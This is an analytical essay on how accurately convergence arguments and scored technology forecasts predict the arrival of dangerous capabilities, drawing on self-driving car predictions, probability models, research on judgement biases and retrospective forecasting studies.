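# How well convergence arguments predict when dangerous technologies arrive

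## What a convergence argument claims and how it can be scored

In a convergence argument, someone observes that the component technologies of a dangerous capability already exist and concludes that the capability itself must be close. People have argued this way about long-range missiles, engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and code-breaking quantum computers, and now do so about artificial intelligence. In technology policy, "convergence" also has a looser meaning: fields growing together and contributing to one another's progress, as in a 2002 American report on converging technologies. A convergence argument in the narrower sense includes a predicted date, or at least a "soon", that people can check later.

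In a current example from biology, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*, from August 2026, lists advances in AI, breakthroughs in biology and a growth in high-risk research among the reasons to fear a human-made pathogen. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID response and has since founded a company to detect biological threats, agrees in the article that there are many barriers to a biological weapon. But with so many people at work, he asks, "what are the chances that no one will succeed in the next five years?" The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from emerging technology, uses "AI convergence" for the way AI can amplify the dangers of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technologies. Its *AI Convergence* says that as AI systems gain the ability to work out the tasks and subtasks behind an objective, "autonomously-initiated hacking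 is also expected to emerge in the near-term".

Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The capability requires a certain set of components.
2. Every component in the set now exists, or soon will.
3. Joining the components into something that works, and works dependably, will not take long.
4. So the capability is near.

People who make the argument usually take care to show that the components exist. They tend not to state the premise that combining them is quick, although the predicted date depends on it. Axios raises two objections to this premise in the biological version of the argument. The work still takes a huge amount of manual laboratory labour, and the synthetic viruses that Stanford researchers made with AI attack bacteria, which is many steps away from making viruses that attack people. On the other side, Axios adds that the Stanford result had been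 in a preprint for nearly a year, so the field may have advanced since. The list of components can also be wrong, because nobody has a complete list for something that nobody has built.

Jha supports the missing premise by arguing that if enough people try, someone will succeed. If n groups each have an independent chance p of succeeding within five years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a hundred groups, that is about 63% if p is 1%, but only about 1% if p is 0.01%. We therefore can't infer much from the number of groups without an estimate of p, which depends on how hard the components are to combine. If the groups are all stuck on the same unsolved step, their chances are also not independent, and all hundred can fail together.

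### Four rungs

Much of the disagreement about whether a technology "exists" arises because people mean different things by the technology. Kott and Perconti (2018) encountered this problem in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, when they scored forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, most of which did well. They point out that a forecaster may mean a component, a full system or the capability that a system gives its user.

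Each of these levels builds on the one before. A component is a technology that is necessary for the capability but not sufficient. An integrated system is a set of components that someone has built into a working whole and tested. A usable capability is what a given actor can reliably do with the system outside a demonstration. The fourth level, which Kott and Perconti did not need, is the harm event, meaning an actual use or accident. It requires someone's intent or error as well as the capability, so forecasting harm partly involves forecasting what people will do.

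Kott and Perconti scored their forecasts on the system rung. They counted a forecast as entirely true if by 2020 some technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it through tests, or if somebody was selling it or using it, even experimentally. They did not require success in real missions, because the chance to run such missions depends on political and military circumstances. That rule is sensible for someone who manages a research budget, but someone who wants to know what a particular adversary can do needs a stricter one, and the same forecasts would probably score worse under it.

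### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a civilian case with public dates for every step. In October 2010, Google's test cars used a laser range finder (lidar), a video camera, four standard automotive radars, a position sensor and Google's own software, according to Robohub's *Google self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010). In 2011, Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* reported that mapping, sensing and location technologies "have converged recently" and that the cars' hardware came off the shelf.

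The same article also describes what was missing. A person had to drive and map each route before the car could follow it. Two people sat in every test car because, as technical lead Chris Urmson admitted, the team had not yet worked out how to handle unexpected events. John Leonard, a roboticist at MIT, recalled that more than fifteen years earlier a vehicle had driven 98.2% of the way across the United States without human intervention, but the remaining 1.8% was still the problem.

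In August 2016, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals, on the road for ride-hailing by 2021 (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). Ford was relying on lidar, artificial intelligence, machine vision and better maps, according to Gritzinger (2016), in *‘Driver Not Required’ by 2021, Ford Says*. In October, Tesla (2016) announced that every car it built would carry "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability": eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward radar and a computer running a neural network. Elon Musk told reporters that "the foundation is laid for the cars to be fully autonomous," though validating the software and winning regulatory approval would take some time. He also said that a car would be able to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 (Fehrenbacher, 2016,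 *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*).

Even the list of necessary parts was in dispute. Michael Harley of Kelley Blue Book, an analyst quoted alongside Tesla's statement, considered the hardware easy to fit because it consisted of cameras, sensors, radars and processors. He thought the critical missing piece was communication between cars.

Tesla missed the date, as *Time's Up* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) reported the following January. Rinehart (2024) lists other promises from the period, including General Motors' plan to mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019, and two more by Musk. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did eventually offer driverless rides to the public. Waymo (2020) dates the first ride in a self-driving car on public roads to October 2015, when a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode through Austin in a vehicle with a top speed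 of 25 mph. The company opened a fully driverless service to the general public on 8 October 2020.

The claim "self-driving cars exist" was therefore true of the components in 2010 and of an integrated system by late 2015. Members of the public could not take a ride home in one until October 2020, and then only around Phoenix.

The horizon of a forecast is the number of years between making it and the date it names. A forecast is too early if the technology arrives after that date, and too late if it arrives before. How large a miss still counts as right is a matter of convention. In one study that Kott and Perconti describe, a forecast could miss by up to 30% of its horizon in either direction, which is three years for a ten-year forecast and about four months for a one-year forecast.

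One of the forecasts below comes from a sceptic, the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Thrun, Google | 2010 | Deployment more than eight years away | Over 8 years | Right |
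| Chris Urmson, Google | 2011 | About a decade until consumers have it | About 10 years | About right, if a taxi counts |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2013 | Self-driving Teslas by 2016 | 3 years | Too early |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | Driverless ride-hailing cars by 2021 | 5 years | Too early |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | About 1 year | Too early |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | A car with no wheel or pedals in about two years | 2 years | Too early |
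| Rodney Brooks | 2018 | No driverless taxi with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | 14 years | Too late on a loose reading |

The two engineers at Google did best, and both worked daily on the problem of joining the parts. But seven forecasts picked for illustration prove little. A base rate, or how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of comparable past cases, would be better evidence. Brooks keeps something close to one, a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his reading none had come true. However, he collected them to show how strong the hype was, and his reading is strict. He does not count a car as driverless if it can call on a remote human for help. He concedes that if Waymo's service in San Francisco counts, his own predicted date for such a taxi was about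 eight years too late.

Some data on how much human help the cars need are now public. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the companies do not advertise the rate and that people believed it to be once every few miles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or 4.9 times per thousand miles, which is about once every 200 miles. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because a count of stops may leave out questions that a remote worker answers while the car keeps moving.

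By any ordinary standard, robotaxis are a usable capability where they operate in 2026. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in late March. Its service reached 14 cities in September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Since mid-October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to hail a car through the app, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

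Tesla is well behind Waymo but making progress. It announced in December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether Tesla's total included supervised driving. By then, Tesla's Cybercab, which has no pedals or steering wheel, was operating in Austin and Dallas. Brooks had written eleven months earlier that Tesla was not on a path to a real service.

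The harm rung can also be dated, to 2023, when a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a person whom a human-driven car had just hit. GM suspended the service late that year and disbanded it in December 2024.

### "Could", "within N years of a decision" and "by year X"

Whether a forecast can be scored depends on its wording. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, as quoted by Axios, says that advances in nanotechnology and genomic editing "could lead to novel biological threats". A future event could confirm this, but no number of years without one would count against it. The phrase "in the near-term" has a milder form of the same problem, because it names no year. Such statements may be good reasons to take precautions, but they can't be used to measure how well anyone forecasts.

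A forecast of "within five years of a decision to build" is conditional, because it applies only if a government decides to build. A US commission on missiles made the best-known forecast of this kind in 1998. Scoring it requires knowing whether and when a government made that decision. If no government did, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. Governments also tend to keep such decisions secret, so the scorer may have to guess when the five years began.

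A forecast that something will arrive "by year X" can be scored once the year is over or the thing has arrived. Until then the forecast is open, and it is a mistake to call it a miss. Waymo (2026) said in February that it was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. That forecast was still open in early December, though meeting it required more than doubling March's half million rides a week.

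People sometimes have good reasons for changing a forecast's wording. When forecasters in the 1990s wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, Kott and Perconti dropped the condition and scored the forecast as a statement that it would be available. This gave them much more to score, but it holds careful forecasters to claims they did not quite make. Jha's question also needs rewording before anyone can score it in August 2031. It lacks a probability and a definition of "succeed", which could mean a result in one laboratory or a weapon that some group can use. A secret programme might also succeed without anyone else finding out.

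### Putting a number on it

The usual measure for forecasts that come with a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A person who gives 90% to an event scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so always saying 90% does better only if more than 70% of the events happen. None of the car executives' promises above came with a probability, but if the people on Brooks's list had put 90% on each of the eighteen predictions that fell due, their average score would be 0.81, because on his reading none of those predictions came true.

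The Brier score doesn't measure how far off a forecast's date was. A forecast of "by 2021" gets the same penalty whether the technology arrives in 2022 or 2060, so it helps to also record how many years too early or too late the forecast was.

This method also works only on things that somebody forecast. Tesla's coast-to-coast drive was a false positive, because it was forecast but did not happen by its date. A list of old forecasts will not include false negatives, which are things that happened without being forecast. Kott and Perconti consider these just as serious, since an unexpected weapon can surprise a country, but they did not try to count them. Brooks found one while reviewing his spaceflight predictions. In 2018 he had made no specific prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by then and 582 times by January 2026.

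## What the existence of the parts can tell us about the date

The existence of the parts is some evidence that a capability is near. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, shows how much. It needs a starting probability (the prior) and estimates of how often the parts would exist when the capability is about to arrive and when it is not.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% chance that a capability will arrive within ten years. If the parts are necessary, assume they already exist in every case where arrival is near. Assume they also exist in half of the cases where it isn't. Out of 1,000 such capabilities, 50 are near and all 50 have their parts, while 475 of the other 950 have theirs too. The forecaster who finds a full set of parts is therefore looking at one of 525 cases, of which 50 are near:

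P(near | parts) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

The probability has almost doubled, but it is still less than one in ten. The result depends heavily on what share of far-off capabilities already have all their parts. If only one in ten did, the probability would be 34%. If nine in ten did, it would be 5.5%, barely above the forecaster's starting estimate.

People who argue from convergence rarely give this number. Estimating it requires looking for technologies whose parts existed for years without the technology itself arriving. Someone who studies only technologies that did arrive will always find that the parts came first, because the parts were necessary.

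A missing part is much stronger evidence about the date than an existing one. If a capability needs a part that nobody can make or expects to make within ten years, it will not arrive in that time.

How long the parts have existed and whether anyone has tried to join them also matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that joining them is easy, with a 20% chance of success each year, or hard, with a 2% chance. After ten years of failed attempts, the chance that it is easy falls from 50% to about 12%. Old parts that people have tried and failed to join can therefore be a reason to expect a longer wait.

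### Steps that must all succeed

Forecasters who assume that the parts can be joined quickly often overlook several separate steps. If a capability needs five more independent steps, each with an 80% chance of succeeding by a given date, the chance that all five succeed by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten steps it is about 11%. A forecaster who leaves out a step in effect gives it a 100% chance of success. One step that is easy to leave out is acquiring tacit knowledge, the skill people learn through practice and contact with those who already have it.

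Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, applied this method to AI. They multiplied ten probabilities to estimate the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and got 0.4%. The lowest of the ten was 16%, for getting the running cost of human-equivalent work below $25 an hour. The highest was 95%, for avoiding a severe depression that derails progress. Five of the ten concern delays from regulation, war and other causes. The other five, on software, costs, robots and manufacturing, multiply to about 1% on their own.

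Allyn-Feuer and his co-author concede that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". To produce an answer of 10%, the ten probabilities would need a geometric mean of about 80%, and theirs is 58%. The forecast is open until 2043, but one item in Allyn-Feuer's track record suggests that people who count obstacles can also misjudge a date, by setting it too late. He lists as a success his 2016 statement that cars able to drive themselves within a limited area would not be on or near the market by 2021, although Waymo's service around Phoenix was open to the public by then.

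In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks the method in general. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate in August 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. Once Trump had cleared four, the same arithmetic implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of winning the nomination, which he did.

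Each probability in such a product must be conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. Yudkowsky thinks people find this very hard to imagine properly, because a candidate who has won four unlikely contests is probably stronger than anyone thought. He adds that people favour middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push the product as low as they like by listing more steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of the problem and adjusted for it, assuming, for instance, that a world on its way to such AI would build chip factories much faster than today and face more risk of war.

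These objections apply to careless use of the method. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and one failure can't show that the method fails on average. A commenter quoted under Yudkowsky's essay, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

Correlation between steps can greatly change the chance that they all succeed. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that the field is in good shape, in which case each of five steps has a 95% chance of success, and a one-third chance that it is in bad shape, in which case each has a 50% chance. Each step has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is 53%, compared with 33% if the steps were independent. Someone who has watched four succeed should give the fifth a 93% chance. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the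 chance that all five succeed is 80%. Steps that compete for the same money or staff can be negatively correlated, and then the chance may fall below 33%.

### Waiting for the slowest hurdle

To estimate how late a technology will be if it misses a given date, we need waiting times, not just the probability that it arrives by then. Suppose a forecaster's list omits three hurdles that each take four years on average to clear. Suppose also that the waiting times are independent and exponential, so the chance of clearing a hurdle in the coming year doesn't depend on how long people have already worked on it.

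If separate teams work on all three hurdles at once, they clear the first after an average of 4/3 years, because any of the three can come first. The second takes another two years on average, and the last takes four more. The average total is about 7.3 years, although each hurdle alone averages four. If each hurdle has to wait for the one before it, the average total is 12 years.

| Hurdles | Average wait | Chance of finishing within five years |
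|---|---|---|
| One | 4 years | 71% |
| Three, worked on in parallel | 7.3 years | 36% |
| Three, one after another | 12 years | 13% |

Someone who noticed only one of the three hurdles would therefore think a five-year forecast fairly safe.

Hurdles are rarely equally hard. If one of three parallel hurdles takes 20 years on average and the other two take four each, clearing all three takes about 21 years on average. Clearing the two easier ones tomorrow would shorten that only to 20. So news reports of rapid progress on most of the components can be accurate and still have little bearing on the date.

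When teams work in parallel and a shared cause clears all three hurdles at the same moment, the average wait drops from 7.3 years to four. When the hurdles come one after another, correlation widens the range of possible dates but leaves the average at 12 years. The exponential assumption is crude, since engineers can often see that they are getting closer. It fits best where a step depends on a discovery that may come this year or in twenty years.

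### Many routes to the same capability

The best case for a convergence argument is that a capability may need only one of several routes to work. With four independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success by some date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A sceptic could examine each route, correctly judge each one unlikely, and still be wrong to think the capability unlikely. Ashish Jha's argument about the number of people at work on biology has the same form, but routes that use different methods are less likely to share an obstacle than groups that all use one method. (The same formula turns a yearly risk into a risk over decades, as in experts' judgments about nuclear war.)

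If the routes share an obstacle, most of the advantage of having several disappears. Suppose all four depend on one unsolved step that has a 25% chance of being solved, and each route has an 80% chance of working once it is. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is just under 25%. Positive correlation therefore lowers the chance that at least one of several alternative routes works, while it raises the chance that a list of necessary steps all succeed. A forecaster who treats the steps as correlated and the routes as independent will get a high probability for both, and ought to have a reason for treating them differently.

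A general-purpose technology can also help by removing several steps at once. If it removed three of the five steps in the earlier example, the chance of success would rise from 33% to 64%. If the technology had only an even chance of being ready in time, the chance of success would be about 48%. Whether a particular technology can do this has to be argued separately for each step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered whether AI would greatly speed up progress in computer hardware, and doubted it because the energy efficiency of chips is approaching physical limits.

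*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that listing many routes to an outcome can lead forecasters to overestimate its probability, just as listing many required steps can lead them to underestimate it. If the true chance of each of the four routes is 5%, the chance that at least one works is 19%. A forecaster who rounds each up to a reasonable-sounding 20% will get 59%.

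### How people judge scenarios and schedules

Most people don't do these calculations when they think about the future. They imagine a way the event could happen and judge how plausible that story is. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how this affects people's probability estimates (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year.

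The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every case of both is also a case of suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would ordinary averages.) Psychologists call this a conjunction error. The forecasters made the same error with a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which they put at 0.22% alone and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

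Different people answered the two versions, so no forecaster gave contradictory answers. The Polish scenario may have reminded its readers of a real danger that the others had overlooked. If so, part of the mistake was that the others' estimate of 0.14% was too low. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something is feasible. They object to relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities, because each added detail makes the story more convincing but the event less likely.

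A causal link between the details seems to cause much of the error. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 58% of students thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. Students also made fewer errors when they estimated counts. When asked for percentages, 65% made the error, compared with 25% when asked for numbers out of 100 men and 11% when also asked to estimate the number of men over 55. These results are a reason to write out the steps of a convergence argument, although Tversky and Kahneman warn that they designed their problems to produce errors and that the rates don't show how common such errors are in ordinary life.

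Later work found limits to the effect. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that it came partly from the ambiguity of "and", and he and Kahneman tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and estimated how many of 100 people like her fitted a description. Asking for numbers did not remove the effect by itself. But in the experiment without filler questions, participants gave average estimates of 21.8 for the less ambiguous "bank tellers and are feminists" and 21.4 for "bank tellers".

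Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people. The effect was clear for Linda. On average, people guessed that 9.9 in 100 people like her were bank tellers and 18.8 were bank tellers and feminists, and the less ambiguous wording gave much the same result. The effect did not appear for James, the rebellious son of artists. People guessed that 18.4 in 100 men like him were Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists. The content of a story evidently matters a great deal, so we can't assume that every detailed technology scenario raises people's estimates.

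Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this. In the first, held before the 1976 presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 students imagined a college football team having a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its win–loss record did not differ. *Coming to Grips With the Past* (De Brigard, 2013) cites several other studies in which repeatedly imagining a future event made people think it more likely.

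The way a question divides up the possibilities can change the answer people give. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, tested this with 603 people and mostly reproduced the results of a 2003 experiment, though some of the original effects did not reappear. This is a problem for both lists of steps and lists of routes, because whoever writes the list decides how finely to divide it.

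Predicted dates have their own bias, the planning fallacy. People expect their own project to go to plan even when they know that similar projects usually ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would hand in their honours theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. That average leaves out four who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real gap was larger. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, the students predicted 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half met even that estimate.

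The predictions were still informative. Students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. By analogy, technology forecasters could be right about which of two capabilities will come first and still expect both too soon.

In a later experiment in the same series, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their prediction with their past experience. Buehler and colleagues also found that observers who predicted when someone else would finish instead overestimated how long the work would take. According to *Backward planning*, other researchers have since found that people underestimate completion times for many kinds of personal, academic and professional work.

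It is less clear how far this applies to new technologies. A student knows what a finished thesis looks like, while the builders of a new weapon may not know all the steps. Promoters of large projects may also give optimistic dates on purpose to win approval, as Buehler and colleagues point out. A chief executive's promise of a driverless car may have more to do with investors than with the planning fallacy.

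### What to look for in past forecasts

Each of these models implies something that we can check against forecasts whose outcomes we know.

| Model | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Parts as weak evidence | Many capabilities failed to arrive for years after their parts existed |
| Steps that must all succeed | Forecasts were mostly too early, and did worse for usable capabilities than for components |
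| Slowest hurdle | Long delays trace back to one obstacle, while the other parts improved on schedule |
| Many routes | Some forecasts were too late because the capability came by a route that few people had considered |
| General-purpose technology | Several long-delayed capabilities arrived within a few years of each other |
| Vivid scenarios | Forecasters gave detailed scenarios higher probabilities than plain outcomes, though the scenarios came true less often |
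| Planning fallacy | People were too early about their own projects, and outsiders less so or even too late |

A run of forecasts that were too early would fit several rows, so the reasons for the delays matter as much as their number. If the slowest hurdle explains the delays, a team that has already cleared it should finish quickly, even while others with the same components remain stuck. The planning fallacy implies that people further from a project forecast it better, but the self-driving forecasts give this only mixed support, since the car executives predicted dates that were too early for their own projects and Google's engineers did not.

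## Large collections of scored technology forecasts

Checking these patterns requires large sets of forecasts gathered by a rule, rather than a selection of famous hits and misses. The best-known set comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. Ratings of 1 and 2 meant the forecast had come true (1 for a remarkable prediction, 2 for a good one), 3 meant "not yet", and 4 and 5 meant an outright error. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

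Luke Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the record of long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation, cheap ground-based missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

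Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for each item, but they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would take even bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour correspond to 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they must have given the first hundred items a higher probability than that. If they had put 90% on each, their Brier score would be about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Muehlhauser concedes that it is unclear how far they were trying to forecast at all. It is also hard to say how good a 45% hit rate is, because there is no 1967 poll of other experts on the same list.

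### Deadlines and windows

Albright's experts judged whether forecasts had come true by their deadline. Kott and Perconti did the same with 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020, taken from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, giving partial credit where a technology did some of what the forecaster expected. The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 forecasts got at least half credit.

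The 76% figure is not the share of predicted weapons that arrived, because several of the statements predict that something will *not* be available, such as electromagnetic guns on ground or air vehicles, and those score well if the technology is missing. The list also contains the opposite forecast, of an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and a similar contradictory pair about lasers. Some forecasts were easy, such as the wide use of computers on the battlefield. Kott and Perconti published their scores in 2018, so a few more technologies may have arrived before the deadline, and some of the forecasts in one source were about 2025.

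They compare their result with a smaller study of mental health care. In 1981, its forecasters judged that nine of 18 scenarios would occur within 30 years and the other nine would not. The forecasters were right about 13. Tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about one time in 20.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) asked the harder question of whether the event happened near the forecast date. They used the 30% rule, under which a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeds if the technology arrives between 2007 and 2013. Arrival in either 2005 or 2015 would count as a failure. By this rule, about 38 to 39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with longer horizons did.

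The Tauri Group, a consultancy, began the work as a project for the Pentagon, and the first round covered 310 verified forecasts. For a larger round in 2012, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Open Philanthropy then commissioned a third round on forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, including some about population, the economy and other non-technology subjects.

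For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins and her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could determine the outcomes of 435. Using the same 30% rule, they counted 152 of these as successes, or 35%. The success rate for the 128 technology forecasts was 37%.

| Collection | Forecasts | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Experts agree on average that it happened by 2000 | About 45% |
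| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Arrival within 30% of the horizon either way | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 on several subjects, horizons of ten years or more | The same | 35%, and 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology in 2020 | A tested system, or one on sale or in use, by 2020 | 0.76 on average |

Mullins found that the success rate did not decline with the horizon, as it had in the earlier round. It was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But the window in which a forecast counts as a success widens with the horizon. For a forecast made in 1967 about 2000, it runs from about 1990 to 2010. A steady success rate is therefore compatible with errors that grow in proportion to the horizon.

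The same firm, using the same rule, therefore got success rates for long-range forecasts of 14% in one collection and about 35% in another, so neither figure is a general success rate for such forecasts. The choice of documents seems to matter more than how far ahead the forecasts look. In Mullins's collection, 19 of 28 forecasts from NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which extrapolated measured trends, were successes, compared with 11 of 61 from a 1964 survey of experts by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

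A wide window also makes lucky hits more likely. Suppose a technology is certain to arrive and equally likely to do so at any time up to twice the forecast's horizon. The window covers 0.6 of a horizon in a period two horizons long, so a forecaster who knows nothing else will succeed 30% of the time. Mullins found that every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess. In a later essay for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser says he doesn't find the study's model of guessing convincing.

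### How 14% and 76% can both be right

The same forecasts can score very differently depending on what counts as a success. In a hypothetical set of ten forecasts made in 2000, each naming a technology for 2020, seven of the technologies arrive before 2014, one arrives in 2018, one arrives in 2030 and one never arrives. Counting every technology that exists by 2020 gives a score of 80%. Counting only those that arrive within six years of 2020, which is 30% of the 20-year horizon, gives a score of 10%.

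This probably explains much of why Kott and Perconti's score is so much higher than the long-range figure from Fye and colleagues. A writer describing the battlefield of 2020 doesn't say that each item will first appear that year. Mullins's team had to read every forecast as giving the year of first appearance, and Muehlhauser objects that this produced many strange verdicts. One RAND forecast was that by 1984 soldiers would be using a light, rocket-type personal weapon. The bazooka had been in service since 1942, so the researchers had to assume that they had misunderstood the forecast.

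The two studies also used different standards for arrival. Kott and Perconti accepted a tested system in any technologically developed country, whereas a forecast in the other collections might require wide use. In Mullins's example, a forecast of flying cars by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

By contrast, Kott and Perconti dropped the forecasters' conditions, which should have lowered the forecasters' score. The horizons also differ, because Fye and colleagues removed forecasts that looked more than 20 years ahead as outliers, while Kott and Perconti used almost no shorter ones.

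The most important limitation for dangerous technologies is that Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They also left out purely naval and air technologies, which were outside their expertise, and technologies too secret to check in public sources. The best published score for long-range weapons forecasts therefore doesn't directly measure how accurately people forecast the weapons that cause the most worry.

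### Too early or too late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time a technology would take as to underestimate it, and Mullins found the same balance for long-range forecasts. If forecasters tend to overlook steps, most of their wrong forecasts should give dates that are too early. These findings are the best evidence in these collections against the idea that technology forecasters are nearly always too early.

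This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Mullins measured error by subtracting the forecast year from the year the event happened, which leaves out events that haven't happened. If 30 of 100 forecast technologies came before their dates, 30 came after and 40 still haven't come, the measurable errors are evenly split between too early and too late, even though 70 of the 100 forecasts were too early. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of human hibernation, for example, can't affect the average, however wrong it was, because human hibernation has no arrival date.

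The deadline studies have the opposite weakness. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's innovations had not arrived by 2000, so those forecasts were too early, or wrong altogether. But an innovation that arrived in 1970 would count as a success, although anyone planning for it in the 1990s would have been badly surprised. Neither Albright nor Kott and Perconti could detect a forecast that was too late. (Deadlines that have not yet passed distort the balance further.)

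Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest share of events that eventually took place, while quantitative methods came closest on the date. In a convergence argument, the same expert often judges both whether the components can be combined at all and when this will happen. The second judgment deserves less trust than the first unless a measured trend supports it.

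### Information and physical technologies

In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field, including defence, aerospace, and biotechnology and agriculture. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap 16 years later. Their 38 forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and their 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 if half credit doesn't count as a success). Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than others, but could not explain the difference from their data.

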